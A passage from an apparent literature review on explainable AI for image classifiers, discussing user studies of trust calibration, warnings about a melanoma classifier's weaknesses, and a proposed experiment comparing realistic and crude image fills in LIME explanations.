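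Müller also found that the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect. Automated scores for both faithfulness and agreement with people usually did not match the results when people used the maps. This suggests that a better fill could improve a map's deletion score without improving people's decisions, though the review did not examine fills specifically.

### Telling people what the model cannot do

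If people don't learn enough from explanations to spot mistakes, it might help to tell them directly about a classifier's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study whose hypotheses and planned analyses they published in advance. They recruited 418 people in the UK to evaluate a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. They varied only the introduction, and everyone used the same display, which showed the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap.

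One group saw no example predictions. A second saw examples in which the classifier was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. In each of 15 cases, participants then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration by comparing these ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases each person had seen.

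The examples made little difference. The warning affected ratings of individual cases, but not answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the warned group's trust was calibrated differently on three of the six measures, and its accuracy estimates were calibrated differently on four. Ventura and colleagues call these differences inconsistent, so they only weakly support warnings as a remedy.

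Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but participants had little to learn from because they weren't told the correct diagnoses. The researchers also could not fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over the 15 cases. The study therefore can't rule out that people would learn from months of use with feedback.

They also report that the set of cases people happened to see accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3 percent for the introduction. They take this as a sign that people noticed how well the classifier was doing. A simpler explanation is that calibration changes with the classifier's accuracy even when people's ratings stay the same. Someone who rates every case at 70 percent will look perfectly calibrated if the classifier is right 70 percent of the time, and 20 points off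 if it is right 90 percent of the time. The set of cases accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in trust ratings, which suggests that much of the 30 percent comes from differences in the classifier's performance rather than in people's responses to it.

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the classifier's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overreliance. It didn't improve accuracy in Chu and colleagues' age experiment, where the average error was 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 when people saw the prediction immediately.

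Chu and colleagues had slightly better results when they showed a range of ages, which was wider when the model was less certain, instead of a single number. The average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the model's own heatmap. The range may also have reduced overreliance. On photographs where people did well and the model did badly, it was the only one of the best-performing displays that did not make people's guesses significantly worse. However, the best displays did not differ significantly, and a friendly character named Pat, who revealed nothing about how the model worked, also brought the error down to 8.0 years.

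Jin and colleagues propose selecting explanations that are more plausible when the classifier is right than when it is wrong, instead of making every explanation as plausible as possible. In their simulations, this let a person and a classifier together outperform either one alone, but they did not test it on people. They first require explanations to be faithful. Otherwise, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong would meet their criterion. Unfaithful explanations like these could help a doctor decide which answers to accept, but would be useless to someone investigating whether the classifier relies on a chest tube.

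Some researchers want to keep plausibility as one requirement among several. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists five criteria for explanations and distinguishes making sense to the user from being faithful to the model, factually true and valid in the field. Afroogh and colleagues want to stop relying on explanations as a source of trust altogether. They argue that experts should test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance on that basis. This would give people a better reason to rely on a system in general, but a doctor could not use certification alone to identify which individual predictions are wrong.

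### Realistic and crude fills with the same users

None of the user studies described here showed the same people both realistic and crude fills for the same classifier. The counterfactual experiments compared counterfactual images with heatmaps, and the experiments with faulty maps or random highlights did not vary how realistic any altered image was. The preference study of semantic segments varied the regions, and the seal study reported no expert ratings. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that realistic fills make users' trust better or worse calibrated.

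An experiment could test whether plausible explanations affect users' trust by explaining one classifier with LIME twice, once covering parts of the image with gray patches and once filling them by inpainting. Some participants would see only the heatmaps, and others would also see the altered photographs, to show whether any effect on trust comes from the maps or from looking at realistic scenes. The classifier would need to make a fair number of mistakes, and the researchers would need to record separately how often people accepted its correct answers and its wrong ones.

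Planting a cue, such as the colored tag in the previous section, would make the result easier to interpret. If the inpainter restored the tag, participants might see a realistic image and a plausible explanation that both hid the classifier's actual reason. If these participants accepted more of the classifier's wrong answers than people who saw gray patches did, the more realistic fill would have caused overreliance.
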